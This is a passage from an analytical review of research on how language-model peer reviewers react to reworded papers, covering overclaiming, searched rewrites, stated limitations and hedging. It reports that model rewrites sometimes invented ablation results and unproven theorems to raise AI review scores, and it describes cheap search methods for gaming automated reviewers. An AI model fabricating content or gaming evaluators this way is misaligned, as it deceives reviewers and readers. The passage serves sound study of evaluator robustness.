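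A single attempt at exaggeration lowered the mean score for six of the seven systems, with mean changes ranging from −0.18 to +0.01 points. The reviewers may have detected some of the exaggeration. But the five other kinds of rewrite, which included padding the abstract and making its sentences more complex, also lowered most scores slightly, so the cause may have been the editing itself.

The exaggerated abstracts also passed the usual checks on meaning. Chen and colleagues showed 21 people with postgraduate degrees one example of each kind of rewrite next to its original. For every kind, including overclaiming, at least 81% agreed that the two texts had the same core research content. They may well have been right, since an exaggerated abstract still describes the same method and experiments, but their agreement does not show that the claims are equally strong.

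The averages again combine opposite effects. Overclaiming raised scores by 0.13 to 0.88 points for papers that a system had first rated below its own average, and lowered them by 0.04 to 0.54 points for the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reviewers are vulnerable to overclaiming in weaker papers. They argue that regression to the mean cannot be the cause because they turned off random sampling, so each system always gives the same score to the same text.

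That argument is mistaken because turning off sampling removes only the variation between reviews of an identical text. The score still depends partly on accidents of exact wording. If a system happens to rate one version of a paper unusually low, almost any edit will tend to raise the score. Nearly every system showed the same split for every kind of rewrite, as we would expect if much of it came from regression to the mean. Splitting a set of neutral paraphrases in the same way would show how much of the effect overclaiming could explain.

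Repeated attempts changed the picture. Chen and colleagues built a search that chooses among their six kinds of rewrite according to the reviewer's scores. They compared it with Kaneko's paraphrasing method on 93 of the papers, using the three systems in the table. Each figure is the average change from the original rating:

| Reviewing system | Paraphrase, first try | Paraphrase, best of ten | Varied rewrites, first try | Varied rewrites, best of ten |
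|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | −0.04 | +0.56 | +0.20 | +0.74 |
| OpenReviewer | −0.19 | +0.74 | −0.10 | +0.89 |
| TreeReview | −0.06 | +0.36 | −0.06 | +0.69 |

On the first try, paraphrases slightly lowered the average score with all three systems. This supports the suspicion that Kaneko's small rise without feedback came from choosing low-scoring papers, although the reviewers also differed.

Most of the later gain came simply from having ten attempts. With OpenReviewer, the varied rewrites beat the paraphrases by only 0.15 points after ten tries, which was not statistically significant. A search doesn't even need to learn anything to produce figures like these. If paraphrases changed OpenReviewer's ratings at random around an average of −0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best of ten would average about

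−0.19 + 1.54 × 0.6 ≈ +0.73,

close to the observed +0.74.

Such a gain can still be real for an author, because these systems always give the same text the same score. The winning abstract would get its high rating again if a conference used the identical system and instructions. But the gain may only show that the rating depends on wording in nearly arbitrary ways, which is a different fault from preferring a particular kind of framing.

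A bigger search can presumably raise ratings further. Li and colleagues took one paper that the ordinary search had not significantly improved and spent about 17 times as much on it. Its rating rose by about 1 point, on top of an earlier gain of about 0.5. This is a single example, and if the reported ratings are the ones that guided the search, they overstate the gain. The ordinary search cost about a dollar per paper, which most authors could afford.

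### One rewrite of the whole paper

Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite each paper once from beginning to end, without a search and without a person checking the result, for about $0.25 per paper. They tested 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers with every combination of four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Ratings rose by 0.45 points on average across the 24 combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them.

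This average is easier to interpret than the gain of 1.31 among successful abstracts because it includes the papers that lost points, the papers were not chosen for their low scores, and nobody picked the best of several versions. It is close to the estimated average gain of 0.33 to 0.50 for abstracts, but achieving that gain required a search.

Rewriting with GPT-5.4 raised scores more than rewriting with GPT-5.1. The two GPT reviewers generally raised their scores more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues relate this difference to earlier findings that models favour text from their own family. Since both rewriting models came from OpenAI, the difference could reflect that preference or a general tendency of GPT reviewers to react more strongly to rewriting.

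GPT-5.1 gave the original papers an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 6.1, both higher than the human reviewers' average of 4.3. With an acceptance threshold of 6, GPT-5.1 would already have accepted many of these papers, so a further rise of 0.45 would probably change fewer decisions than it would with a stricter reviewer.

However, the rewriting model received a machine-written review of the original, with its score and criticisms, and was told to earn a higher score. One of the four sets of instructions also asked for wording that would bias an AI reviewer. The 0.45 points therefore measure what an author can gain from one automatic revision guided by a review, which may be more than polishing alone would achieve.

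### More hedging, more emphasis and some invention

Baumann and colleagues compared the words that the models had added and removed, averaged per paper:

| Kind of word | Added | Removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging ("may", "suggests") | 52.4 | 29.4 | +23.0 |
| Emphasis ("strong", "robust") | 33.5 | 23.0 | +10.5 |
| Transitions ("however", "therefore") | 43.9 | 47.1 | −3.2 |
| Common academic words ("propose", "novel") | 218.9 | 223.7 | −4.8 |

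They report the first two changes as increases of 78% and 45%. These percentages compare the words added with the words removed, so the papers did not necessarily end up with 78% more hedges.

Scores rose while hedging increased, so a paper can gain points without sounding more certain everywhere. Cautious wording throughout a paper lowered scores in the experiments of Macharla Vasu and colleagues, but the amount of hedging here was much smaller. In a 6,000-word paper, 23 extra hedges come to about 4 per thousand words, compared with 12 in those cautious rewrites. Some of the new hedges also probably qualified claims that the review had criticised, since the instructions asked for well-supported claims of appropriate scope.

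Some of the edits changed more than the wording. Baumann and colleagues read five papers chosen at random from those that had gained at least one point from an AI reviewer. Most of the edits were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. But one paper had a new ablation (an experiment that varies one part of a method to measure its effect) with invented accuracy figures. Another had a new theorem without a proof. A third had a section that answered the reviewer's questions with generic explanations. Elsewhere the models had added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

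Five papers with large gains are not enough to estimate how common this is among all 60, but the rewrites of these five did change the papers' content. A reviewer that believes a new ablation is real has a sensible reason to raise its score. A human reviewer might be fooled too, because invented figures in a plausible table are hard to spot without the data. Failing to detect a fabrication is a more serious failure than being swayed by tone.

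In the rhetoric study, where the rewriting models were told to preserve the findings, GPT-5.5's combined favourable rewrites barely raised scores. GPT-5.4, an older model from the same company, raised them far more in Baumann and colleagues' experiment. This may be because GPT-5.4 was free to add material and had been given a review, but the two studies also used different reviewers and papers.

### The objection that rewriting improves papers

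A paper may deserve a higher score if a model has made it clearer and answered a reviewer's criticisms. Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can improve readability and grammar, but they argue that these revisions add no real experiments, aim at the preferences of an AI reviewer, and are not checked by a human author. Conferences hold authors responsible for every statement in a paper, so anyone who submits such a revision unread risks committing plagiarism or misconduct.

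This is a good argument against submitting unchecked rewrites. It does not settle whether the higher scores were wrong, since some of the increase may reflect clearer writing, which can deserve credit. Baumann and colleagues cite the added style words and invented passages as signs that the gains were undeserved, but they did not measure how much of the 0.45 points came from either.

They also argue that even if rewriting made papers clearer, it would harm the field, because papers rewritten for the same kind of reviewer become more alike. In embeddings of the abstracts and introductions, the average similarity between different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting. The shift is consistent but modest, and part of it may come from using only two closely related rewriting models. Papers rewritten with a wider range of models might converge less, unless the reviewers all rewarded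 the same style.

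## Stated limitations and reframed weaknesses

Most of the rewrites so far made a paper's good points more prominent or its claims firmer. Authors can also admit a paper's weaknesses, leave them out, or present them as deliberate choices. An author who wants a high score may suspect that admitting them is a mistake. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), which proposes a system for drafting lists of limitations, gives fear of rejection as one reason authors withhold them.

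NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers for its 2026 Evaluations and Datasets track that authors should in general be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. It gave its reviewers the same instruction in 2025. Because the instruction applies only "in general", reviewers could still mark a paper down for a serious flaw that its authors admit. The NeurIPS main track also has a category for papers whose main contribution is to explain a negative result, though the standard for their significance and originality is high.

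A language-model reviewer receives such a rule only if its prompt includes it. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, includes the NeurIPS sentence in its prompt. Many other prompts leave it out, so what models do without it matters too.

### Repeating what the authors admit

Concern about stated limitations began with a finding about the text of reviews. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) took 500 papers with an explicit statement of limitations and measured how many key points each statement shared with the paper's human reviews and with a review by GPT-4o. The overlap was 4.5 times as large for GPT-4o. Three other models of the time (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V2.5 and Qwen 2.5) also repeated the stated limitations more than human reviewers did.

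One of their examples is a paper on adding noise while training a language model. The paper stated four limitations: it relied on one main benchmark, did not fully test the largest models, mostly used fixed settings, and could not explain why the method worked. GPT-4o listed all four as weaknesses.

Ye and colleagues worried that authors could steer a model's review by choosing which limitations to state. An author might admit a minor gap, such as a missing experiment on one dataset, and run the experiment while waiting for the reviews. If the model then made that gap its main criticism, the author would have an answer ready. This would be hard to call cheating because conferences encourage authors to state limitations.

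The study does not show that such steering works. Ye and colleagues compared reviews with limitations that authors had already written, and did not test whether adding a minor limitation would displace a more serious criticism. Some of the repetition may also be harmless, since stated limitations are often real. Human reviewers may see little point in repeating them, in which case the ratio of 4.5 would partly reflect what those reviewers chose to leave out.

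Overlap also doesn't measure the effect on the rating. Admitting limitations lowers the score if the model counts each one against the paper, but it might raise the score if a minor admission takes the place of a serious criticism.

### Deleting the limitations

In an early test, reported in *AI-Driven Review Systems*, Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024) introduced ten kinds of error or shortcoming into papers and compared GPT-4's scores before and after. For one of the ten, they removed the discussion of limitations, expecting a good reviewer to penalise its absence. They report that GPT-4 penalised overclaiming most. They chart the effect of removing the limitations but do not discuss its size.

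Any drop in score in that test could also come from shortening the text. Ye and colleagues put 1,000 papers through each of three reviewing systems, and longer papers tended to get more positive ratings. In the deletion test introduced earlier, Guo avoided this problem by cutting a similar amount of background text from a control copy.

Guo began with 27 public papers. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had already reviewed all of them without recognising any. GPT-6 Astra marked the passages in which the authors stated weaknesses of their own work, including failures and negative results. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked each passage, because a negative finding can also be a paper's main result, and deleting it would remove the paper's contribution. Guo read the marked passages in four of the papers and dropped four passages that did not belong. The final sample was the 21 papers with at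 least 300 characters of stated limitations.

The two GPT models reviewed each version twice, and Opus 5.5 reviewed it once. After each review, the model estimated the paper's percentile among all submissions, from 0 (weakest) to 100 (strongest). The percentile can show smaller changes than the rating, which has only four levels on the form Guo used.

For each paper, the change is

percentile without limitations − percentile without background text.

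A positive change would mean that the paper did better once its limitations were gone, and so that stating them had cost it something. Both averages were negative:

| Reviewer | Average change | 95% interval | Largest cost of stating limitations | Largest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | −1.1 | −2.5 to +0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −1.4 | −4.0 to +0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

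The last two columns restate the ends of the intervals. Papers scored slightly lower without their limitations, but both intervals include zero, so the test does not establish that stating limitations raises scores. It is much better evidence against a penalty for stating them, since both intervals exclude an average penalty of even one percentile point but include a gain of two points.

A shift of 0.8 points would rarely change a decision. In Guo's main set of reviews, Opus 5.5 gave a favourable rating to papers that it placed above roughly the 52nd percentile, so only a paper almost exactly on that line would be at risk. In the deletion test, Opus 5.5 accepted the same four papers in both versions. That is weaker evidence than the percentiles, because 21 papers are too few to rule out occasional flips. If deleting limitations changed 13% of decisions, the chance of seeing no change would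 still be

0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05.

The sample is also too small to show which papers, if any, are exceptions. After the stated limitations were removed, the GPT models scored two papers at least 3 points higher and four at least 3 points lower. Two reviews of the same unedited paper typically differed by 2 points, so most of these changes could be noise. But even with an average change near zero, very damaging admissions could still lower the scores of a few papers.

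Such papers may be rare in this sample. Of the 27 candidates, 15 had won awards and 12 were ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, so at least nine of the final 21 were award winners. Award winners probably have fewer weaknesses to disclose than typical rejected papers.

The choice of control matters too, because Guo used neutral background passages, which a reviewer might hardly miss. Stated limitations tell the reader where a method applies, so deleting them may make a paper less informative. The small drops could come from the lost information rather than from any reward for honesty. The reason makes little difference to an author deciding whether to cut the passage.

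### Why an admission may cost so little

Deleting a limitation seldom hides the weakness. If the researchers in the earlier image-classifier example delete the sentence "We tested only two datasets", their results table still lists only two datasets. A reviewer that reads the table can raise the same objection, and the researchers have lost the chance to show that they know about it.

The kind of weakness may also matter. Guo sorted the criticisms in 678 reviews by four models and found that complaints about limited scope were more common in favourable reviews than in unfavourable ones, by 6 to 27 percentage points depending on the model. Criticisms of the evaluation method were more common in unfavourable reviews. Authors often admit to narrow scope, and these models evidently often accept papers despite it. The models may also mention scope mainly when they have found nothing worse.

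Claude models from Opus 5 on listed honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 50% to 67% of their reviews of Guo's main sample, compared with 18% for the older Opus 4.6. Guo's prompt contained ICLR's review form but did not tell the models to reward honesty. But this praise does not necessarily raise the rating, and the newer Opus versions accept far fewer papers than Opus 4.6 does.

A clear statement of limits may raise the GPT models' scores for a different reason. In Guo's main sample, 50% to 79% of these models' reviews included the criticism that a paper's claims went beyond its evidence. A sentence that restricts a claim could prevent that criticism. This is consistent with Liao and colleagues' experiment on single paragraphs, in which deleting specific qualifications lowered the scores.

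In their *LLM-REVal* simulation, Li and colleagues counted how often abstracts used words about topics such as bias, risk and limitations. The reviewing model gave lower scores to human-written papers with more of these words, but higher scores to machine-written papers with more of them. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to framing, since the machine-written abstracts discussed the same topics in a positive tone.

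That explanation fits poorly with the human-written papers, where abstracts with more of these words scored lower even though they were more positive in tone by the study's own measure. The result also concerns papers that study the limitations of language models, which is different from admitting limitations in one's own work, and papers on such topics may differ from others in many other ways.

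### Weaknesses presented as design choices

Authors can also state a weakness but describe it more positively. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic system that revises a paper in response to its machine reviews and keeps a revision only if the next reviews are more favourable. The dataset contains more than 500 unpublished preprints, chosen because models had given them middling scores.

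The system could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could also rephrase the methods and the analysis of results without changing the facts, but it could not change the existing data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reviewed the papers under ICLR's full guidelines, three times per version. After at most eight rounds, ratings had risen by 1.21 points on average, and 75.1% of papers had gained at least one point.

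Choosing the best version inflates such a figure, but probably not by much here. Repeated reviews of one text had a standard deviation of at most 0.28 points, so the best of eight equally good versions, with three reviews each, would appear better by about

1.42 × 0.28 / √3 ≈ 0.23 points.

This accounts only for chance differences between reviews of identical text. A version may also win because its exact wording happens to raise that reviewer's scores. Reviews by a model that had not guided the revisions are a better check. They showed an average gain of 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 from the guiding model on the same subset. Most of the gain carried over, but it ranged from 0.13 to 1.93 points across pairs of models.

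Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the reviews from each round with the original ones. It judged that the paper's strengths came across better in 86.1% of rounds, and that criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. Criticism was harsher even in 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall score rose, so additional praise could outweigh it.

Yang and colleagues conclude that it is easier to impress these reviewers than to talk them out of a criticism, and that attempts to talk them out of one often backfire. The contrast between praise and criticism supports the first claim, but the second is harder to justify. If the edits had no effect on criticism, reviews would still come out harsher about half the time by chance, and they did so less than a third of the time. Each round also combined several edits, so this figure does not isolate the effect of trying to answer a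 criticism. Some of those attempts probably did draw attention to a weakness, but the study does not show how many.

The system sometimes removed self-critical words such as "preliminary". In rounds that included this edit, perceived strengths rose by 1.66 on a scale from −10 to +10, less than the average of 2.19 for all rounds, but the system kept 40% of these rounds, compared with 31% overall. Removing modest wording may have helped a little, but it does not look like the main source of the gains.

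### One paper that went from 3 to 6

Yang and colleagues describe in detail one paper that proposed a way to measure how well a simplified representation of data preserves the original, and tested it with five methods on two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave the paper a 3 and listed six weaknesses. After the revisions, it gave the paper a 6 and raised the scores for soundness, presentation and contribution from 2 to 3 each. It no longer listed three of the weaknesses and criticized the other three more mildly.

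The clearest example is the treatment of the two datasets. The first review called for a more comprehensive evaluation. The revised paper described the same datasets as complementary, and the next review repeated that description among the strengths and objected more mildly to the narrow scope. The reviewer seems to have adopted the paper's description, although the amount of evidence was the same.

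The paper also lacked a comparison with a rival type of measure. Once the paper included an explanation of why that comparison was impractical, the reviewer acknowledged this and softened its objection. Yang and colleagues call this a failure to distinguish a considered decision from an excuse written after the review. But a human reviewer who sees only the revised paper can't tell when the authors thought of the reason either. The reviewer can check whether the reason is sound and whether the remaining evidence supports the claims.

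Some of the other criticisms may have disappeared for good reason. The first review criticized the paper for having no analysis of computational complexity, and the revision added one. If that analysis was correct, a reviewer should drop the criticism. The revision also added a formal proposition with a proof. The proposition restated a known relationship, so it deserved little credit as a new result, but it might have made the argument easier to check. Calling these revisions purely presentational is therefore too strong.

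A human check raises the same doubt about the wider experiment. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and scored how well each part of the content was preserved. They judged 20 of the 30 pairs to have the same content overall. On a scale where 2 means the same and 1 means partly different or unclear, the experimental setup averaged 1.93, but the main claims averaged 0.97.

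Yang and colleagues treat a paper's main claims as part of its presentation. This fits their rule of holding the evidence fixed, but a rewrite that preserves content should also keep the scope of the claims. Part of the average gain of 1.21 points may come from papers that claimed something different after revision. The reviewers were wrong to reward any new claims that went beyond the evidence, but a higher score could be right if the revision made an exaggerated claim more modest, which the system could also do.

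The reviewers' scores still reflected real weaknesses to some extent. When a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, such as using only one dataset, ratings levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5.

### Why the results can all be right

The same weakness can appear in a paper in very different ways. For the image classifier, the authors might write:

| Treatment | Invented example | Effect on scores |
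|---|---|---|
| Stated limitation | We tested the method on only two datasets, and it may not work on others. | No clear change when Guo deleted such statements |
| Hedges on every claim | The method appears to address the problem, and the results suggest that it may improve accuracy. | Lower with all six models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested |
| Weakness presented as a virtue | We chose two complementary datasets that cover the main conditions of use. | One of many changes in revisions that gained 1.21 points on average |

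A stated limitation usually takes up a few sentences and doesn't change the main result, so the abstract can still report, for example, that accuracy rose from 71% to 74%. Hedges throughout a paper cast doubt on the result. This difference could explain why Macharla Vasu and colleagues found a penalty for cautious wording while Guo found no clear penalty for admitting limitations.

The rhetoric study by Li and colleagues fits this account. None of its six kinds of framing was a limitations section, but limiting a paper's claims to the tested settings throughout lowered its rating on average. Stating that a paper used two datasets may therefore hardly affect its score in a paragraph near the end, but lower it when the statement qualifies every claim.

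Presenting the weakness as a virtue gives the reviewer a new reason to value the paper. Models seem prone to repeat what authors write about their own work, including the limitations they admit, as Ye and colleagues found, and the praise they give it, as in Yang and colleagues' example. Such praise may be accurate. If the authors really chose the two datasets because they differ in an important way, they should explain that, and the explanation deserves some credit.

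This account is still partly a guess, because the experiments differ in more than the wording. Guo used newer models than the other studies did, and those models may be harder to sway. Guo also deleted text, which avoids the side effects of having a model write new prose. Applying all three treatments to the same papers, with the same reviewers, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the wording.

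Adding a limitation should also be tested separately from removing one. In Yang and colleagues' example, the revised paper disclosed some limitations, and the two new criticisms in the next review matched them. Ye and colleagues had feared this, but the revision changed too much else to show whether the disclosed limitations helped the score. An experimenter could add one true but minor limitation to an otherwise unchanged paper, add a neutral sentence of the same length to another copy, and count how many of the original serious criticisms remain in each review.

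## How wording reaches the score

A reviewing model might rate a confident paper higher because the prose reads better, because it accepts the authors' account of their own work, or because it has learned to penalize hedging. The overall rating alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the rest of the review offers some clues. A review usually opens with a summary based on the paper's own text, so the paper's framing can enter the review before the model makes any judgement. The rewriting studies measured the strengths, weaknesses and scores that follow the summary.

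### Praise and criticism

Macharla Vasu and colleagues used another language model, Gemma 4, to mark each phrase in the reviews that praised or criticised one of 16 aspects of a paper, such as presentation, methodology or novelty. For each aspect, they subtracted the number of critical phrases from the number of favourable ones, then compared the results for the two versions of the same paper. A program confirmed that every marked phrase occurred in the review, but this doesn't show that Gemma 4 assigned each phrase to the right aspect.

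Presentation gained the most from confident wording. Its balance of compliments over complaints rose by 0.29 mentions per review, but this gain barely correlated with the change in rating (r = 0.04). Native-like English also improved the balance for presentation, by 0.16, while the overall rating hardly changed. These reviewers can evidently detect better writing without giving the paper a higher rating.

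Reviews of the confident versions were also more favourable about methodology, theory and contribution. Across reviews, the share of favourable mentions correlated strongly with the rating (r = 0.81), and Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the extra praise contributed to the preference for confident papers. It may have, but the correlation would be just as high if a model judged the paper overall first and then wrote a review to match. Some of these models reason before they answer, so they may choose a rating before they list any strengths. One test would be to give a model the cautious paper with the strengths and weaknesses from the confident paper's review, and ask only for the scores.

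Comparing a single pair of reviews can mislead. In the abstract-rewriting study by Li and colleagues, one paper's rating from Gemini 3 Flash rose from 3 to 6 after its abstract was reworded in a way meant to keep its exact meaning. The second review had warmer praise, fewer weaknesses, and higher scores for soundness and contribution. However, trivial edits also change reviews a great deal. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) switched papers between American and British spelling, turned active sentences into passive ones, added small language errors or changed the layout. Only 27% to 57% of the distinct assertions in the reviews from before and after an edit appeared in both, depending on the reviewing system. The model that matched the assertions made some mistakes, but a weakness can disappear from a review after an edit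 that has no bearing on it.

### Soundness and contribution scores

In the abstract-rewriting study, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the presentation score, although a new abstract can't make the experiments sounder. This also happened with reviewers that weren't used in the search for a better abstract. It suggests that confident wording does more than make a paper read better, because otherwise the presentation score should have risen most.

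This evidence is weaker than it looks because Li and colleagues included only papers whose overall rating had risen significantly. If a model's rating normally moves more with its soundness and contribution scores than with its presentation score, papers selected for a higher rating will show larger gains in soundness and contribution even where the gains were due to chance. The same selection affects their finding that a paper's eight ratings agreed more closely after rewriting, because a paper passes a significance test more easily when its new ratings are close together.

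The rhetoric study doesn't have this problem because it kept the papers that lost points. Li and colleagues found that the choice between bold and cautious novelty claims, and between the two ways of framing the evidence, affected contribution and soundness scores more than presentation scores. Narrower scope mainly lowered contribution scores.

They also measured how closely changes in each sub-score followed changes in the overall rating. The table gives the rank correlations under the ordinary instructions, averaged over the two rewriting models. A value of 1 would mean that the papers with the largest gains in rating also had the largest gains in that sub-score.

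| Reviewer | Soundness | Presentation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

For four of the five reviewers, the rating moved mostly with the contribution and soundness sub-scores. Claude Sonnet 5's ratings followed none of the three sub-scores, so the sub-scores do little to explain why its ratings changed.

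Presentation scores that seldom change can't track the rating closely. This may explain the result for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose presentation scores varied about half as much as its contribution scores. It doesn't explain the result for Qwen 3.5 Flash, whose rating followed contribution far more closely than presentation even though its three sub-scores varied by similar amounts.

A more serious problem is that the rating and the sub-scores share a baseline review. If that review is harsh, they all appear to rise together. The table may therefore mainly show how each model's scores usually move together, whatever the cause. Li and colleagues call the pattern co-movement and do not claim that the sub-scores cause the rating.

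The strict instructions allowed better rhetoric to affect mainly the presentation score. Under them, GPT-5.5's presentation scores rose by only about 0.01 points on a four-point scale, while its soundness scores rose by about 0.10, averaged over favourable and unfavourable rewrites. GPT-5.5 therefore responded to something in the rewritten papers that it did not score as better presentation.

Better prose probably explains part of the effect for some models, but it can't explain all of it, because three of the six models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested gave cautious papers lower scores for soundness without scoring them significantly lower for clarity.

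A sub-score is also an imperfect measure of how a model rates one quality, because the model produces all the scores in a single review and one general impression may influence them all. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *JudgeProfile*, a study of how language models choose between two answers to a question. They had 21 models compare the answers on 87 attributes, one per call, and collected the overall choices separately. They could then distinguish how a model rates the answers on each attribute from how much weight that attribute has in its overall choice.

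Even when two models preferred different answers, they agreed on about 86% of the attribute comparisons, so much of their disagreement came from how they weighted the attributes. Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy (64%) and on whether the final answer was correct (66%). The same method would suit research papers. If a model asked only about soundness still scored the cautious version lower, the wording would have changed its assessment of soundness. If the difference disappeared, the lower overall score would more likely come from a general impression.

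### Taking the authors' word for it

Authors routinely explain why their work matters, and a language-model reviewer without an independent assessment may repeat their explanation. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, which compares human and machine reviews of journal articles from one British university department. For each of 15 articles, two of the researchers closely read one human review and three by ChatGPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

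The models had particular trouble recognising weak work. The human reviewer of one article wrote that its results might be useful where the study took place but were unlikely to attract notice elsewhere. Gemini's review described the same article as showing "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Langfeldt and colleagues point out that it is hard to reach a judgement as harsh as the human reviewer's from the paper alone, because authors rarely write that their results have no wider use. A specialist can also draw on knowledge of which questions in the field are worth asking.

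This interpretation is based on a few reviews, and there are other explanations. Langfeldt and colleagues also suggest that models may give high scores as encouragement, since people often use them to improve their own drafts. Gemini gave 3 out of 4 in 95% of its ratings of the full PDFs, so it would have missed most weak papers however they were worded. Scores did not always match comments either. ChatGPT-4o gave one paper the top score while advising its authors on how to make the work more rigorous.

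A larger study of finance papers fits the suggestion better. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from two finance meetings in 2024 and checked which ones the field's top three journals published over the next two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after allowing for the authors' reputation. The scores' predictive power came entirely from GPT-4o's judgements of correctness and exposition, not from its judgements of originality and significance. Giving it a referee guide that stressed importance did not help. GPT-5 showed the same split between correctness and contribution.

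A model that accepted authors' claims that their work is important would produce this result, because nearly all authors at a selective meeting make that claim. But importance may also be hard for both editors and models to predict. Lu and colleagues did not vary what the authors wrote, so their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the rhetoric study, rewrites with bolder claims of novelty and broader claims of scope received higher average ratings. This is the best direct evidence that reviewers give some credit to what authors assert. They don't accept everything, though, since Chen and colleagues' exaggerated abstracts did not raise scores on average at the first attempt.

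### Whether reviewers check the reasoning

A reviewer that checks each claim against its supporting results should be less swayed by wording. To test this ability, Dycke and Gurevych damaged the logic of good papers and changed almost nothing else.

A paper can be treated as a chain of support. The method has to be able to produce the results, the results have to support the conclusions, and the conclusions together have to support the main finding. When a paper overclaims, its conclusions don't support its main finding. Checking the later links requires little outside knowledge, since the claims and the evidence are both in the paper.

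GPT-4o-mini mapped this chain in 133 accepted papers on artificial intelligence and language processing and then broke it in one of three places:

| Link | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Turn a correlation into a cause, reverse a cause, or drop a condition | A model that beat certain earlier methods now beats all existing ones |
| Conclusion | Add a result that the experiments did not produce | A 5% gain in accuracy acquires an "even greater" gain of 7% |
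| Result | Weaken or reverse the evidence | A consistency score of 0.907 in a table becomes 0.807 |

This produced 391 damaged papers. For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 versions with the neutral changes to spelling, grammar and layout described above. Twelve combinations of model, prompt and reviewing system then reviewed every paper. GPT-4.1 was the most capable of the general models. For each review, Dycke and Gurevych counted the comments about soundness, measured the share of positive statements and recorded the score.

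None of the twelve systems reacted significantly more to broken logic than to neutral edits on any of these measures. The strongest average reaction, from Reviewer2, was about an eighth of the usual spread of changes after neutral edits.

A null result is only as good as the experiment's ability to detect an effect. If σ is that ordinary spread, and damaged and neutral versions vary about equally, the difference between their averages has a standard error of roughly

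σ √(1/391 + 1/540) ≈ 0.07σ.

With a correction for twelve comparisons, the tests would usually have detected a true difference of about a quarter of σ. They could have missed a small reaction, but not a consistent penalty for broken logic. Dycke and Gurevych also ran an artificial reviewer that always reported the flaw and lowered the score, and their tests easily detected the effect. This confirms that the measurements work when the reviewer catches every flaw, though a real reviewer might catch only a few.

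Some of the flaws were also debatable. Three researchers judged that about 90% of a sample of the edits made the paper less sound, but their agreement on this was low. Even a careful reader might not be troubled by a score of 0.807 instead of 0.907.

Dycke and Gurevych's experiment doesn't test whether confident wording works because nobody checks it, since they changed the logic and left the tone alone. Their average also combines edits that strengthen a claim with edits that weaken the evidence, so it could be near zero even if a reviewer rewarded the bolder claims and marked down the weaker results. To test whether the lack of checking explains the effect of confident wording, an experimenter could have a model list the evidence for each main claim before scoring, and see whether the score gap between confident and cautious versions shrinks.

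Newer models may check more. Guo found that recent GPT models often criticised papers for claims that went beyond the evidence, although a model could make that complaint routinely without checking anything. The finance study also found useful information in GPT-4o's judgements of correctness. However, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that reviewing models missed verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. Earlier studies in which models found many errors may have tested an easier task. Dycke and Gurevych give the example of a mistake in a standard formula, which a model can spot with little reasoning by recalling the correct version.

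### Hedges in ordinary answers

The penalty for hedging also appears outside peer review, in tasks that don't require judging novelty or importance. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* describes a test with short factual answers. A model added a hedge or a booster to each answer, people checked the result, and other models, given a reference answer, judged whether the answer was correct.

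GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in their plain form, 91.2% with boosters and 73.7% with hedges. On a second set, hedging lowered its acceptance rate from 88.9% to 82.3%. Hedging lowered the acceptance rate of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, from 95.0% to 47.8% on the first set, while GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. People who judged a sample of 100 answers were about 87% accurate on all three versions.

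Hedging also raised GPT-4o's accuracy at rejecting wrong answers from 82.1% to 88.6%. It seems to have made the model more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong. Some of the hedges give a reason for rejection, since an answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" could reasonably count as a refusal even if the right name follows. A phrase like "the results suggest" in a paper is a much milder hedge.

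These judges are old by now, but they show that a failure to check can't be the only explanation. They were given the correct answer, and comparing two names takes very little reasoning.

### What training may have taught them

Stronger papers tend to sound more confident, and conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews. A model trained on that material could learn to treat confidence as a sign of quality without learning to check whether it is justified. This is plausible but remains conjecture, because the rewriting experiments changed only the papers, not how the reviewer models were trained.

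Better evidence points to another source, the reward models that developers often use to train chat models. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with boosters 0.82 and statements with hedges −1.86. The human choices showed a similar bias against hedges, but no preference for boosters.

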